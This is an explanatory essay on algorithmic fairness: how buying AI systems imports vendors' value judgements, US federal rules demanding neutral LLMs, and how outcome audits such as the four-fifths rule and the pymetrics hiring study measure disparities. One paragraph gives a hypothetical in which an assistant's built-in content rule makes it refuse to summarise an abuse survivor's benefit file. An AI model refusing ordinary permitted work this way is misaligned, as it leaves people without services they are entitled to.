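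Making the base rates equal in the data may not remove a disparity between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who tried this with hiring records. The groups appeared to reach parity by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies instead.

### Statistical and structural approaches

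Perfect crime records would not satisfy everyone either. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that past discrimination helped produce the different reoffending rates, but that calling an algorithm unfair for measuring them accurately would be misleading. Advocates of a structural approach reply that accuracy is too narrow a standard. They want to assess the system together with the social conditions that produced its data.

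*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of attempts to correct vendors' early warning systems after the fact, draws on work arguing that equal error rates do not ensure equal justice when the basic structure of society is unjust. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses a related view, which it attributes to Lazar and Stone. On this view, if two countries use the same system and both find a ten-point gap in false positive rates, the gap is worse in the country where the disadvantaged group already suffers more injustice. If so, an auditor could not reach a verdict from the error rates alone.

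But then the auditor needs some way to measure background injustice. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes measuring it through the social conditions that shape people's lives, rather than only through attributes such as race. This could help show why base rates differ, but it would not determine how much a court should adjust its threshold in response.

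Smola and Smola are similarly sceptical of metrics, on statistical grounds. They consider criteria that compare two groups' averages of some quantity, such as the share of each group that a system selects. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, no finite list of such criteria can guarantee fairness, because some further comparison will always reveal a difference. For instance, two groups might have the same average age but different numbers of people under 25.

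The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it counts any difference between the groups as possibly unfair, even one that nobody would object to. In the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two mathematically chosen criteria. Smola and Smola themselves recommend choosing criteria for the people affected instead of working through a checklist.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses "structural" in a more technical sense, for systems in which people's outcomes depend on their connections or their place in a ranking. One of his examples is a route planner that keeps traffic moving but steers pedestrians away from shops in certain neighbourhoods. Every route could be good for the person walking it, so checking recommendations one by one would not reveal the harm to the shopkeepers.

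For bail, the two approaches are closer than they appear. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who defend the single threshold, also suggest that courts could offer released defendants social services or replace detention with supervision. A false positive would then harm a defendant of any group much less than a stay in jail would.

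## How does buying a system import or impose value judgements?

An institution that buys a decision system also gets the value judgements its vendor made while designing it. The vendor has already chosen the target variable and usually a default threshold, often with other customers in mind. But buyers can also use contracts to impose their own values, as the US federal government has been trying to do with LLMs since July 2025.

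### What comes with the software

Suppose the invented city buys a fraud model instead of training one, and the vendor's default threshold is 10. If the scores are true probabilities, using this threshold means treating a missed fraud as nine times as bad as freezing an honest household's payments. With the city's old threshold of 25, it was three times as bad. The benefit office has made the city's policy much harsher just by leaving the default unchanged.

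The city could change the threshold, if the contract and the software allow it. Changing the target variable is harder, because it means training a new model. The hospitals had this problem with their care-management tool, which predicted cost instead of need. Buyers of the same system can also share its skew. If many employers use the same hiring model, the same applicant may get a lower score at all of them.

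Sometimes the buyer doesn't know what the vendor chose. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS in sentencing, and a defendant named Loomis challenged this, partly because of how the program might treat gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General conceded that this was "a serious constitutional question" but advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and the Court declined it. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about this, and concluded that it left the vendor to decide how to treat gender. Ignoring gender overstates women's risk, as the Broward County scores showed, but accounting for it means treating the sexes differently.

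With an LLM, the judgements can come from several companies. A benefit office might buy an assistant from a reseller, which got it from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. The model's developer chose the post-training and the content rules, and the software firm wrote the system prompt. Suppose the developer trained the model to avoid descriptions of violence, which is sensible for a chatbot that children use. Even if the reseller doesn't know about this rule, the rule could make the office's assistant refuse to summarise the file of a claimant who has fled an abusive partner. Her claim would then wait while others went through.

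### Price, speed and contracts signed unseen

The way a buyer scores bids can also contain a value judgement. Suppose two vendors bid for a one-year contract with a city. Vendor X bids $200,000, and its model would send letters to 500 honest households and freeze their payments. Vendor Y's model catches as many frauds but would do this to only 300 honest households. The city awards points for price in inverse proportion to the bid, so the cheapest bid gets 50 points and one twice as high gets 25. It also gives 5 points to the model with fewer false positives. If the bids are otherwise equal, Vendor Y wins only if it bids less than about $222,000. The city is therefore willing to pay up to about $111 to spare each additional honest household the letter and the freeze, though whoever wrote the scoring scheme probably didn't think of it that way.

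*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Nari Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves. Cost was central to purchasing decisions, and several employees recalled turning a system down because it was too expensive. The usual software review covered matters such as security and ease of use, but typically not whether the system's predictions were valid. When one city bought a chatbot, the risk that it would give false answers never came up in discussions with the vendor.

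The quickest ways to buy a system also involve the least scrutiny. A full tender in these cities had six steps, but many purchases skipped most of them. In some cities, employees could buy a cheap tool with a purchasing card without telling anyone. They could also accept a free tool or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had already signed. The city then often accepted the vendor's terms unchanged. Spending limits tie scrutiny to how much money the city could lose, which is a poor guide to how much a system could harm residents. Palantir, for instance, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free.

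Even in a full tender, cities could not use a paywalled system until they had signed the contract. Once harms appeared, some employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, but cities often did not renegotiate. One city discovered, while struggling to reach its vendor, that its contract entitled it to five phone calls. A contract may also determine who pays if somebody sues the city for bias, which matters more now that claimants are testing in court whether vendors are themselves liable.

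The seven cities are not typical, because the researchers found them through personal contacts and large cities were overrepresented. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel behind, so the average American city may well scrutinise its purchases less. Three of the seven had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools.

### Is buying software a way of making policy?

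Mulligan and Bamberger argue that buying a system is often a policy decision. When a US agency adopts a policy, administrative law generally requires it to give reasons based on evidence and to let the public comment. Purchases are largely exempt from these rules because lawmakers assumed that a contract only carries out existing policy, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge one. But a model's threshold or target variable can determine how an agency treats thousands of people. An agency that buys the model therefore adopts a policy without the reasons, evidence or public comment it would have needed if an official had written the same policy.

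Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of a US Department of Agriculture system that looked for fraud in food-stamp transactions. In 2002 the department used its results to bar several grocery stores from the food-stamp program. The stores served mainly Muslim East African communities. The signs the system treated as suspicious included large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found innocent explanations. Women from these communities often shopped in groups of two or three, and many families lacked transport, so they bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat for the freezer. They also ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Whoever designed the system had decided to apply one model of normal shopping to everybody. Mulligan and Bamberger regard that decision as policy, and I think they are right, since it determined whose habits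 counted as normal.

Another example is PredPol, a program that dozens of US police departments bought off the shelf without any public process. A police chief who buys PredPol also adopts its theory of crime, perhaps without realising it. The program uses a model developed for earthquakes and assumes that each crime can set off "aftershocks" nearby. Aftershocks become rarer with time and distance, but it is not obvious that burglaries do, or that every type of crime has the same effect.

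Agencies often cannot say what they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of the problem the model was meant to solve or how anyone would measure its success.

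Mulligan and Bamberger go too far when they conclude that governments "play no role in setting important policy", since Allegheny County evidently knew its own model well. An agency can't hold a public consultation about every setting in every program it buys. Mulligan and Bamberger would reserve the full process for design choices that limit an agency's later discretion or depend on contested values. They would also have a central team of experts help agencies that lack technical staff.

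Publishing a fraud model's criteria can defeat its purpose. If the Department of Agriculture had announced that it was looking for even-dollar totals, the grocers could have explained theirs, but a dishonest shopkeeper could have switched to uneven totals such as $49.37. Some cities refused Brauneis and Goodman's requests partly for this reason. An agency could still publish the more general choice, to use one model for all communities, without helping anyone cheat.

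### What vendors disclose when cities ask

A buyer can try to fill these gaps by making vendors explain their systems before the sale. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments founded in 2023, wrote a FactSheet for this, with 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten public officials. The products included chatbots for residents and tools for reviewing building permits.

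Two of the researchers scored how much each vendor disclosed, from 1 (little or nothing relevant) to 3 (substantive information). Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 scoring a 3. On training data, 22 scored a 1. One of these wrote only that it used "tens of thousands of images", and another that it collected its data by proprietary methods. Even vendors who named the type of data rarely said whom it described. For example, one permit tool was trained on past files from municipal permitting departments, but the vendor did not name the municipalities.

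Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a way to measure performance. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This is weak evidence against skew, since high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority group. None of the vendors reported a test on a public dataset, so officials could not compare the products.

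Officials used the FactSheets in three ways. Some wanted a product description, and one said they did not care about the programming, only about whether the product solved the problem. Others wanted to judge quality but could rarely do so from the answers, so agencies often relied on security and management certificates instead, which provide little information about bias. The third use, treating a vague answer as a reason to ask another question, was more successful. For example, if a vendor writes that mandatory human review takes care of bias, an official can ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One privacy specialist thought a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it.

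Vendors had understandable reasons for writing so little. They expected competitors to use public records requests to obtain anything they wrote. Those who had built their product on another company's model often did not know what that model was trained on.

The scores measure disclosure, not skew, so a system with a poor FactSheet may still be fair. They also come only from vendors who chose to submit a FactSheet to the coalition, and other vendors may disclose less. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments combine them with independent audits, trial periods and their own tests. This seems right to me, because the coalition's review mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete, not that it is true.

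### The US government as a customer

Federal agencies have more bargaining power than a city does, and the Trump administration has used it to demand political neutrality from LLMs.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the LLMs that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers must also not intentionally build partisan judgements into an LLM's answers unless the user asked for those judgements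 or can readily see them.

A developer who tells an LLM in a system prompt to favour one party breaks that last rule if the prompt is hidden, but may not if it is published. The rule also doesn't cover unintended leans, such as the one Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained only to prefer true statements. The general demand for neutrality might cover such leans, but then the vendor would be responsible for something it may not know how to remove.

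On December 11, 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies how to apply the executive order to their contracts. The memo repeats the order's two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to put the principles into all new LLM contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

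The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, then spent most of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause. One early draft would have stopped an AI system from refusing a request because of its vendor's "discretionary policies". The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that this could override the vendor's safety rules. The government was already in a similar dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and that all federal agencies were later ordered to stop using the company's technology. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in September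 the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a supply chain risk, although the commerce secretary had suggested that the company's relations with the president were good.

A later draft, from June, banned vendors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in their models. It drew more than 75 comments, many of them hostile. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade group's objection that contractors who only run or resell somebody else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

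The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles". The contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM so that it prioritises accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to test the LLM for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors", and can suspend its use at any time. In June's draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor fixed the problem.

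According to Harper, the Pentagon followed on October 20 with a memo to its purchasing officials. The memo makes compliance with the executive order and M-26-04 mandatory and supplies three templates: one for choosing which disclosures to demand, one for telling bidders what to submit, and one for the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of a particular purchase.

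GSA adopted its clause as a "deviation", which lets it depart from its regulations before formally changing them. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause was still in force as a deviation at the end of November, and the formal rulemaking was still to come.

### What a vendor has to supply

Most of the evidence that vendors must supply is paperwork they already have, even though the principles sound demanding. The table combines M-26-04 with two accounts of the GSA clause, the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

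| | Required in every case | Only if the agency asks |
|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | A policy on acceptable uses; a summary card about the model, system or data; user guides; a way for users to send feedback | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests; system prompts; content filters; training done abroad; changes made to comply with foreign rules; changes made by a reseller |
| GSA clause | Subcontractors' attestations and records of the checks made on them; notice within 72 hours of a serious violation, and within seven days of a change that materially increases bias | Documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" |

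A vendor can meet M-26-04's minimum without showing any test results for political bias. The summary card often includes benchmark scores, but the memo does not specify which ones. If the agency asks for more, the vendor has to report the bias tests it has run, and some developers do test for political bias. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

These rules also address only a small part of the problem of skewed decisions. They apply to LLMs, so they don't cover a conventional fraud model like the invented city's unless an agency decides otherwise. Even when an LLM screens claims, none of the compulsory documents has to include how often the model wrongly flags honest people or whether that rate differs between groups.

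### Should a government buy neutrality?

The federal rules are easier to defend than many of their critics allow. Any customer may specify what it wants, and governments have long used their purchases to promote values. Johnson and colleagues mention programmes that favour minority-owned businesses or sustainable products. A public body that serves people of all parties has good reason not to want a partisan assistant, especially since, as Peters argues, political bias is less taboo than racial bias and the law protects people from it less. The optional disclosures are also well chosen, because they cover system prompts and resellers' changes, which a buyer at the end of a long supply chain cannot otherwise see. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries about the GSA clause, but she told Will that evaluating LLMs for bias is something "we very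 much do want".

Critics object that the order is not neutral, because it names one outlook, DEI, as a dogma. The order's principle applies equally to dogmas of the right, and a defender could reply that DEI is only an example. But a vendor that wants to keep its contract will look hardest for the fault the president has named. Suppose a model has two equally large leans, one towards DEI and one against it, and the vendor can remove only one. The vendor will presumably remove the lean towards DEI, which will make the model less neutral because the two leans no longer offset each other.

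Merve Hickok, whose organisation has pressed OMB for stricter rules on buying AI, thinks enforcement is already uneven. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok even after the model produced claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. These incidents are serious and suggest that a vendor can conspicuously violate the truth-seeking principle without losing its contract, but they don't establish how Grok's overall lean compares with that of other models the government uses.

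The word "neutral" is also unclear. Suppose 90 of 100 sound studies find that a benefit cut increased homelessness, and an official asks an LLM to summarise them. Giving both conclusions equal space would treat the two political sides alike but misrepresent the evidence, while giving the majority finding nine tenths of the space would be accurate but might look partisan to supporters of the cut. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality but offers no test for deciding which summary is neutral.

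GSA's final wording avoids part of this difficulty by asking for accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told Will that the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was. But the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" raises the same question. An official might ask how many foreign-born households received letters, and the LLM might add that investigators have sometimes labelled such households unfairly. Readers would disagree about whether that addition is useful context or ideology. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves some room for political pressure on vendors, though less than the earlier drafts did.

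Hickok's main complaint is that vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier OMB memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, she writes, but M-26-04 does not mention it for LLMs. A developer can also tune a model to do well on a popular benchmark without making it better in use. She adds that users' complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. That is only partly right, because M-26-04 also requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, though it does not guarantee that the public will hear about those violations.

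The GSA clause could answer the complaint about self-evaluation, since it lets the government run its own tests, but whether those tests are better will depend on how officials design them. Publishing the questions and scoring rules would let outsiders check whether an agency penalises left-wing and right-wing content equally, but it would also let vendors tune their models to pass. Secret tests are harder to game, but a vendor that loses a contract cannot tell whether its model was biased or an official disliked its answers.

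## What can be learned by comparing the decisions that different groups received?

Comparing the decisions that different groups received can show how uneven a system's results are and whether chance could explain the gap, but not what caused it. This comparison, called an outcome audit, needs only a record of each decision and of each person's group, so the auditor doesn't have to see the model.

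### An outcome audit, step by step

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a model that recommends some applicants for an interview. In one year, 400 white and 100 black people apply to be store managers, and the model recommends 200 of the white applicants and 35 of the black ones. An auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Define the decision and the groups. Here the decision is a recommendation for a store manager's job, and the groups are black and white applicants.
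2. Calculate each group's selection rate. It is 50% for white applicants and 35% for black applicants.
3. Divide each group's rate by that of the most selected group. This gives the impact ratio, which for black applicants is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70.
4. Compare the ratio with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a lower ratio is evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact.
5. Check whether chance could explain the gap, usually with a two-proportion z-test.

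The z-test divides the gap between the two selection rates by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate, 0.47. The denominator is 0.056, so *z* is 0.15/0.056, or about 2.7. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time. By convention, auditors call a gap statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, which chance produces 5% of the time.

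The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with three other federal agencies. The rule was meant to be applied with judgment. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may mean little if the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 may still matter if the gap is both statistically and practically significant.

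The four-fifths rule is unreliable when there are few applicants. With a fifth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the supermarket's impact ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be only 1.2. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that the rule often raised false alarms when the groups did not really differ. For example, if 80 white and 20 black applicants all have an even chance of selection, the black rate will fall below four-fifths of the white rate about one time in five. When there are very many applicants, the z-test can flag gaps that few people would call serious. If a model recommends 50% of 40,000 white applicants and 48% of 10,000 black applicants, z is 3.6, although the ratio is 0.96.

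An auditor who tests many jobs needs to correct for chance findings, because about one in 20 fair jobs will show a significant gap by luck. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction ranks the jobs by p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance), from smallest to largest, and compares each p-value with its own limit. For five jobs, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and keeps that finding and every one ranked before it. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.20, the auditor keeps three findings, where a plain 5% cutoff would have given four. On average, no more than about 5% of the findings kept this way should be false.

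The verdict can depend on which decision the auditor counts. Suppose that 3,000 of the invented city's 10,000 households are foreign-born, and that 450 of them get a fraud letter, compared with 350 of the 7,000 native-born households. The selection rates (the shares left alone) are 85% and 95%, so the impact ratio is 0.89, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Yet foreign-born households are three times as likely to get a letter. The four-fifths rule rarely flags a disparity when nearly everybody receives the favourable decision, so an auditor of a fraud model should also compare the rates of the unfavourable decision.

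### Four million applications and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outcome audit of hiring software so far. It covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all scored by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that are supposed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model turns the results into a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average it does not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the employer is unlikely to look at those again.

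Researchers at pymetrics had previously pooled the results of all positions and found nothing that would attract a regulator's attention. Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled their data, but a different one when they tested each position separately:

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
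| Positions with enough data to test | 877 | 748 | 883 | 772 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 4 (0.5%) | 6 (0.8%) | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 0.8% | 1.6% | 14.7% | 25.9% |

A position counts as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is still significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Without the correction, 136 positions would have adverse impact against black applicants instead of 82. If pymetrics had recommended black applicants for those 82 positions at the rate of the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

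The 25.9% figure is the share of black applicants' applications that went to such a position. The share of black applicants who applied to such a position is higher, at 30.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives 25.9% as the share of applicants. It also states that these tools "increase racial bias", which the study cannot show because nobody knows whom the same employers would have picked without pymetrics.

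Testing each position separately is closer to the guidelines, which refer to the selection process "for a job". It also makes more sense, as an example with two jobs shows:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
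| Both jobs pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.98 |

The model for the finance job is badly skewed, but most black applicants applied to the warehouse, so their results outweigh the finance results when the two are pooled. Stanford HAI gives a slightly different example, in which a tool favours black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so the two skews cancel out. That can also happen, but only four positions in the real data showed adverse impact against white applicants, so dilution probably explains more of the result than cancellation does.

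Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the warehouse recommends 60% of every group and the finance firm 30% of every group. If 80% of one group applies to the finance firm, 80% of the other applies to the warehouse, and the rest of each group applies to the other employer, the pooled rates are 36% and 54%, a ratio of 0.67. An auditor who receives only pooled figures therefore can't tell whether pooling has hidden a skew or exaggerated one. This is a weakness of New York City's audit law, because the official guidance appears to let vendors merge data from many employers.

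### How could a debiased model still be skewed?

To build a model for a client, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role. It then trained the model to distinguish these results from those of random people in its database. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) describes these employees as the top performers in each role. Whether or not they were top performers, the target variable was something like "plays the games as our current staff do", and the client influenced the model mainly through its choice of staff.

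The games include no questions about race, and the models aren't given names or CVs. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Bana guesses that behaviour in the games works as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having the player pop balloons, and she points out that caution may mean something different for a person at the poverty line than for one who has never missed a meal. She adds that the employees whose data was used to train the models were probably not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but she acknowledges that the study didn't test either.

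The vendor, pymetrics, tried to prevent this by designing its games to avoid scores that correlate with protected groups. It also released audit-AI, a program that checks models against the EEOC's guidelines. In 2021, Wilson and colleagues published an audit that they had conducted with pymetrics's cooperation and funding. They inspected seven models, found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact, and concluded that it had passed. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents that audit as an example of accountability done well.

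These findings can all be true, because a model that satisfies the four-fifths rule on a test group may violate it among actual applicants who differ from that group. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so this is only one possible explanation. Still, it suggests that an employer should ask for results from real applicants to the job it is filling, as well as evidence that the vendor debiased the model.

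### Rejected everywhere

Because one vendor scored every application, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people from employer to employer. They found 42 models that more than one employer used. Someone who applies to two employers that share a model gets the same score from both, since pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. Few applicants did this, but even different models often agreed. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position independently turned away 41.8% of its applicants, that figure would be only about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

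The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections may therefore be distinctive of centralised software. But the economists had designed the fictitious CVs to be about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant could be rejected everywhere even if recruiters decided independently. People who keep getting rejected also have more reason to keep applying.

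A simulation avoids that last problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 models, which produced results for 939 of the applicants. Each of these was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the simulated applicants applied only to jobs related to those they had really sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent. So the models tend to reject the same people, though the simulation can't show whether those people would have done the jobs badly.

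### How far do the pymetrics results reach?

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, because they could not test those where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. The total is probably an undercount, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among those they left out.

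The data end in 2022 and come from a single vendor, whose games may have little in common with software that reads CVs. Many of the applicants were also outside the United States (London was the most common city), so the four-fifths rule is often a benchmark here rather than the applicable law. The company that now owns pymetrics did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

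The most important gap is the lack of any measure of job performance. The researchers could establish that the models recommended black applicants less often for certain positions, but not whether the models were good at picking employees.

### What does a gap in selection rates prove?

The EEOC's guidelines apply the disparate-impact doctrine to hiring. If a hiring procedure has adverse impact, the employer normally needs a study showing that the procedure predicts or reflects job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

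The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, rejects that approach as unconstitutional. It argues that a gap should lead to liability only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination, because otherwise employers will take race into account to close the gap. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discriminated against firefighters who had earned promotion by discarding the results of an exam because white firefighters had done better. The worry about incentives is reasonable. But a model can acquire a skew from its data without anyone intending it, so a test for intent would miss many of the cases that outcome audits are good at finding.

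The opinion does not change the statute. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, according to SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

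A gap in selection rates can have several causes. Suppose 60% of the supermarket's white applicants have managed a shop before, compared with 30% of its black applicants, and the model recommends 70% of experienced applicants and 20% of the others, regardless of race. That produces the selection rates in the example, 50% for white applicants and 35% for black applicants. The gap disappears when the auditor compares applicants with the same experience.

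Similar results for applicants with equal experience don't necessarily show that the model is fair. If the chain used to pass over its black employees for promotion, comparing applicants with equal experience hides the effect of that discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes this point about redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods to avoid lending to minorities. An auditor who compares only borrowers from the same neighbourhood will miss the discrimination, because the lender discriminated by neighbourhood. Including the wrong qualification in a comparison can therefore hide a skew, though leaving out a relevant one can also make a fair system look skewed. The auditor has to make a value judgement about which qualifications are legitimate.

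Equal selection rates prove even less than unequal ones. A model that selected applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for every large group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this an illusion of neutrality, in which a tool looks fair because it is incompetent.

### Are the selected members of one group more successful?

The economist Gary Becker proposed a way around the problem of unequal qualifications. Instead of asking how often a lender approves each group, an auditor can ask how often the approved borrowers repay. If black borrowers repay more often than white ones, the lender has presumably approved only exceptionally safe black applicants, which would be a double standard. This is called the outcome test. (The name is confusing, since an outcome audit compares decisions, while Becker's test compares what happened afterwards.)

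The outcome test has a flaw known as infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical example of police searches. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance. For black drivers, the two figures are 1% and 50%. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, so the test wrongly suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion. A double standard would show up among drivers close to the threshold, but the test averages over everyone above it.

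Using selection rates and success rates together does not always help. In another of their examples, police search 71% of drivers in a red group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while for a blue group the figures are 64% and 44%. Both comparisons suggest a bias against the red group. That conclusion is correct if officers search red drivers when the risk that they carry contraband is at least 30%, but search blue drivers only when it is at least 35%. But thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers can produce exactly the same four figures if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group, and in that case the bias is against the blue group.

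Simoiu and colleagues respond by estimating the thresholds with a statistical model. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory. However, the estimates depend on the form of the model, because the data alone cannot determine the thresholds.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, return to the simpler approach and prove when it is safe. Suppose a lender approves group B less often than group A, and group B's borrowers repay more often. The proof that B faces a higher threshold runs roughly as follows:

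1. Assume the opposite, that B's threshold is no higher than A's.
2. If B's applicants are generally at least as creditworthy as A's, the lender should approve B at least as often. It does not.
3. If B's applicants are generally less creditworthy, B's approved borrowers should repay no more often than A's. They do.
4. Either way there is a contradiction, so B's threshold must be higher.

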